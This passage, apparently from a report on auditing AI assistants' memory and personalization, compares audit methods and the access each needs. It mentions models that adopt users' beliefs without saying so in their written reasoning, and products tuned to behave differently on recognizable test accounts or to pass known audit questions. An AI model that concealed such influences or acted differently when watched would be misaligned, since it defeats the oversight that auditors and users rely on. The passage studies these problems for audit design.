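Recognizing an invented claim is different from recognizing that a trait changed a recommendation. The loan experiment described earlier is closer to the second task, and in it Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited religion when religion had changed a decision. The reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer doesn't solve the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested models that could pick up a user's beliefs from emails, messages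 and notes, and found that a model can adopt those beliefs without saying so in its written reasoning. Training models to mention such influences more often might only teach them stock phrases. A self-report can therefore give an auditor a reason to investigate, but the lack of one is no evidence that the assistant followed the rule.

### What access an outside auditor needs

The tests require very different kinds of access, and each leaves something undetected.

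| Test | Access required | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping one stored trait | Control over the assistant's memory and permission to ask thousands of questions | Proxies, fresh inferences, and effects on features that nobody scored |
| Swapping a whole history | Many test accounts on the real product | Which remark caused the difference, and whether the trait or the topic mattered |
| Editing internal activity | The model itself, including its parameters | Traits whose pattern the auditor can't find or isolate |
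| Reading retrieval logs | The complete text given to the model for each answer | Whether anything in that text changed the answer |
| Asking the model | An ordinary account | Any influence that the model doesn't report |

The election study illustrates how hard it is to audit a consumer product from outside. Cen and colleagues decided against testing chatbots such as ChatGPT, although most people use models that way. The chatbots limited how many questions a user could ask, and at the time it was hard to stop earlier conversations from influencing later ones. Creating new accounts every day would have been too expensive. The researchers instead used companies' developer interfaces, which cost about $33,000 plus $11,300 in free credits.

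An auditor can use a developer interface to give the model any memory along with a question, and can repeat the test cheaply. But this tests the model with a simulated memory and leaves out the company's system for storing and selecting notes. If that system would have kept Dana's disorder out of career questions, the audit would report a breach that users never experience. The audit could also miss a real breach, for example if the company's system attaches old conversations that the auditor didn't include.

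An outside auditor would therefore need a test mode of the product itself. It should let the auditor set and read the memory, keep the same version of the model throughout a test, allow thousands of repeated questions and record the full text that the model reads. If a system stores its profile of a user as numbers, the auditor can't swap a trait by editing a sentence. The auditor could still swap whole histories, or adapt the method that Li and colleagues used to infer stored information from an assistant's choices. That method doesn't depend on how the system stores the information.

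Examining the model's internal activity requires more trust on both sides. Datta and colleagues expected companies to resist giving outsiders their models and data, and proposed an internal auditor or a trusted third party. Their method also assumes that the company provides accurate information and doesn't try to evade detection, which is reasonable when a company checks its own product but not when a regulator investigates a complaint. A company that can recognize test accounts could apply stricter rules to them, so a regulator would also want some test accounts that look like ordinary ones.

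Testing for proxies in real users' data raises its own privacy problem, because the auditor has to know which users have the trait. Companies seldom record this, so the auditor may have to infer it. Datta and colleagues defend such inferences by arguing that their purpose is different, and a use limit relies on the same reasoning. Testing with invented users avoids the problem, but an assistant may behave differently with real people, whose histories are longer and messier.

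The results also go out of date. Some of the abrupt shifts in the election study were not explained by any announced update, and a new version of a model or its memory system could undo a safeguard that had worked the month before. An auditor would need to repeat a smaller set of questions regularly and keep some of them secret, so that the company couldn't train its assistant to pass only the audit questions.
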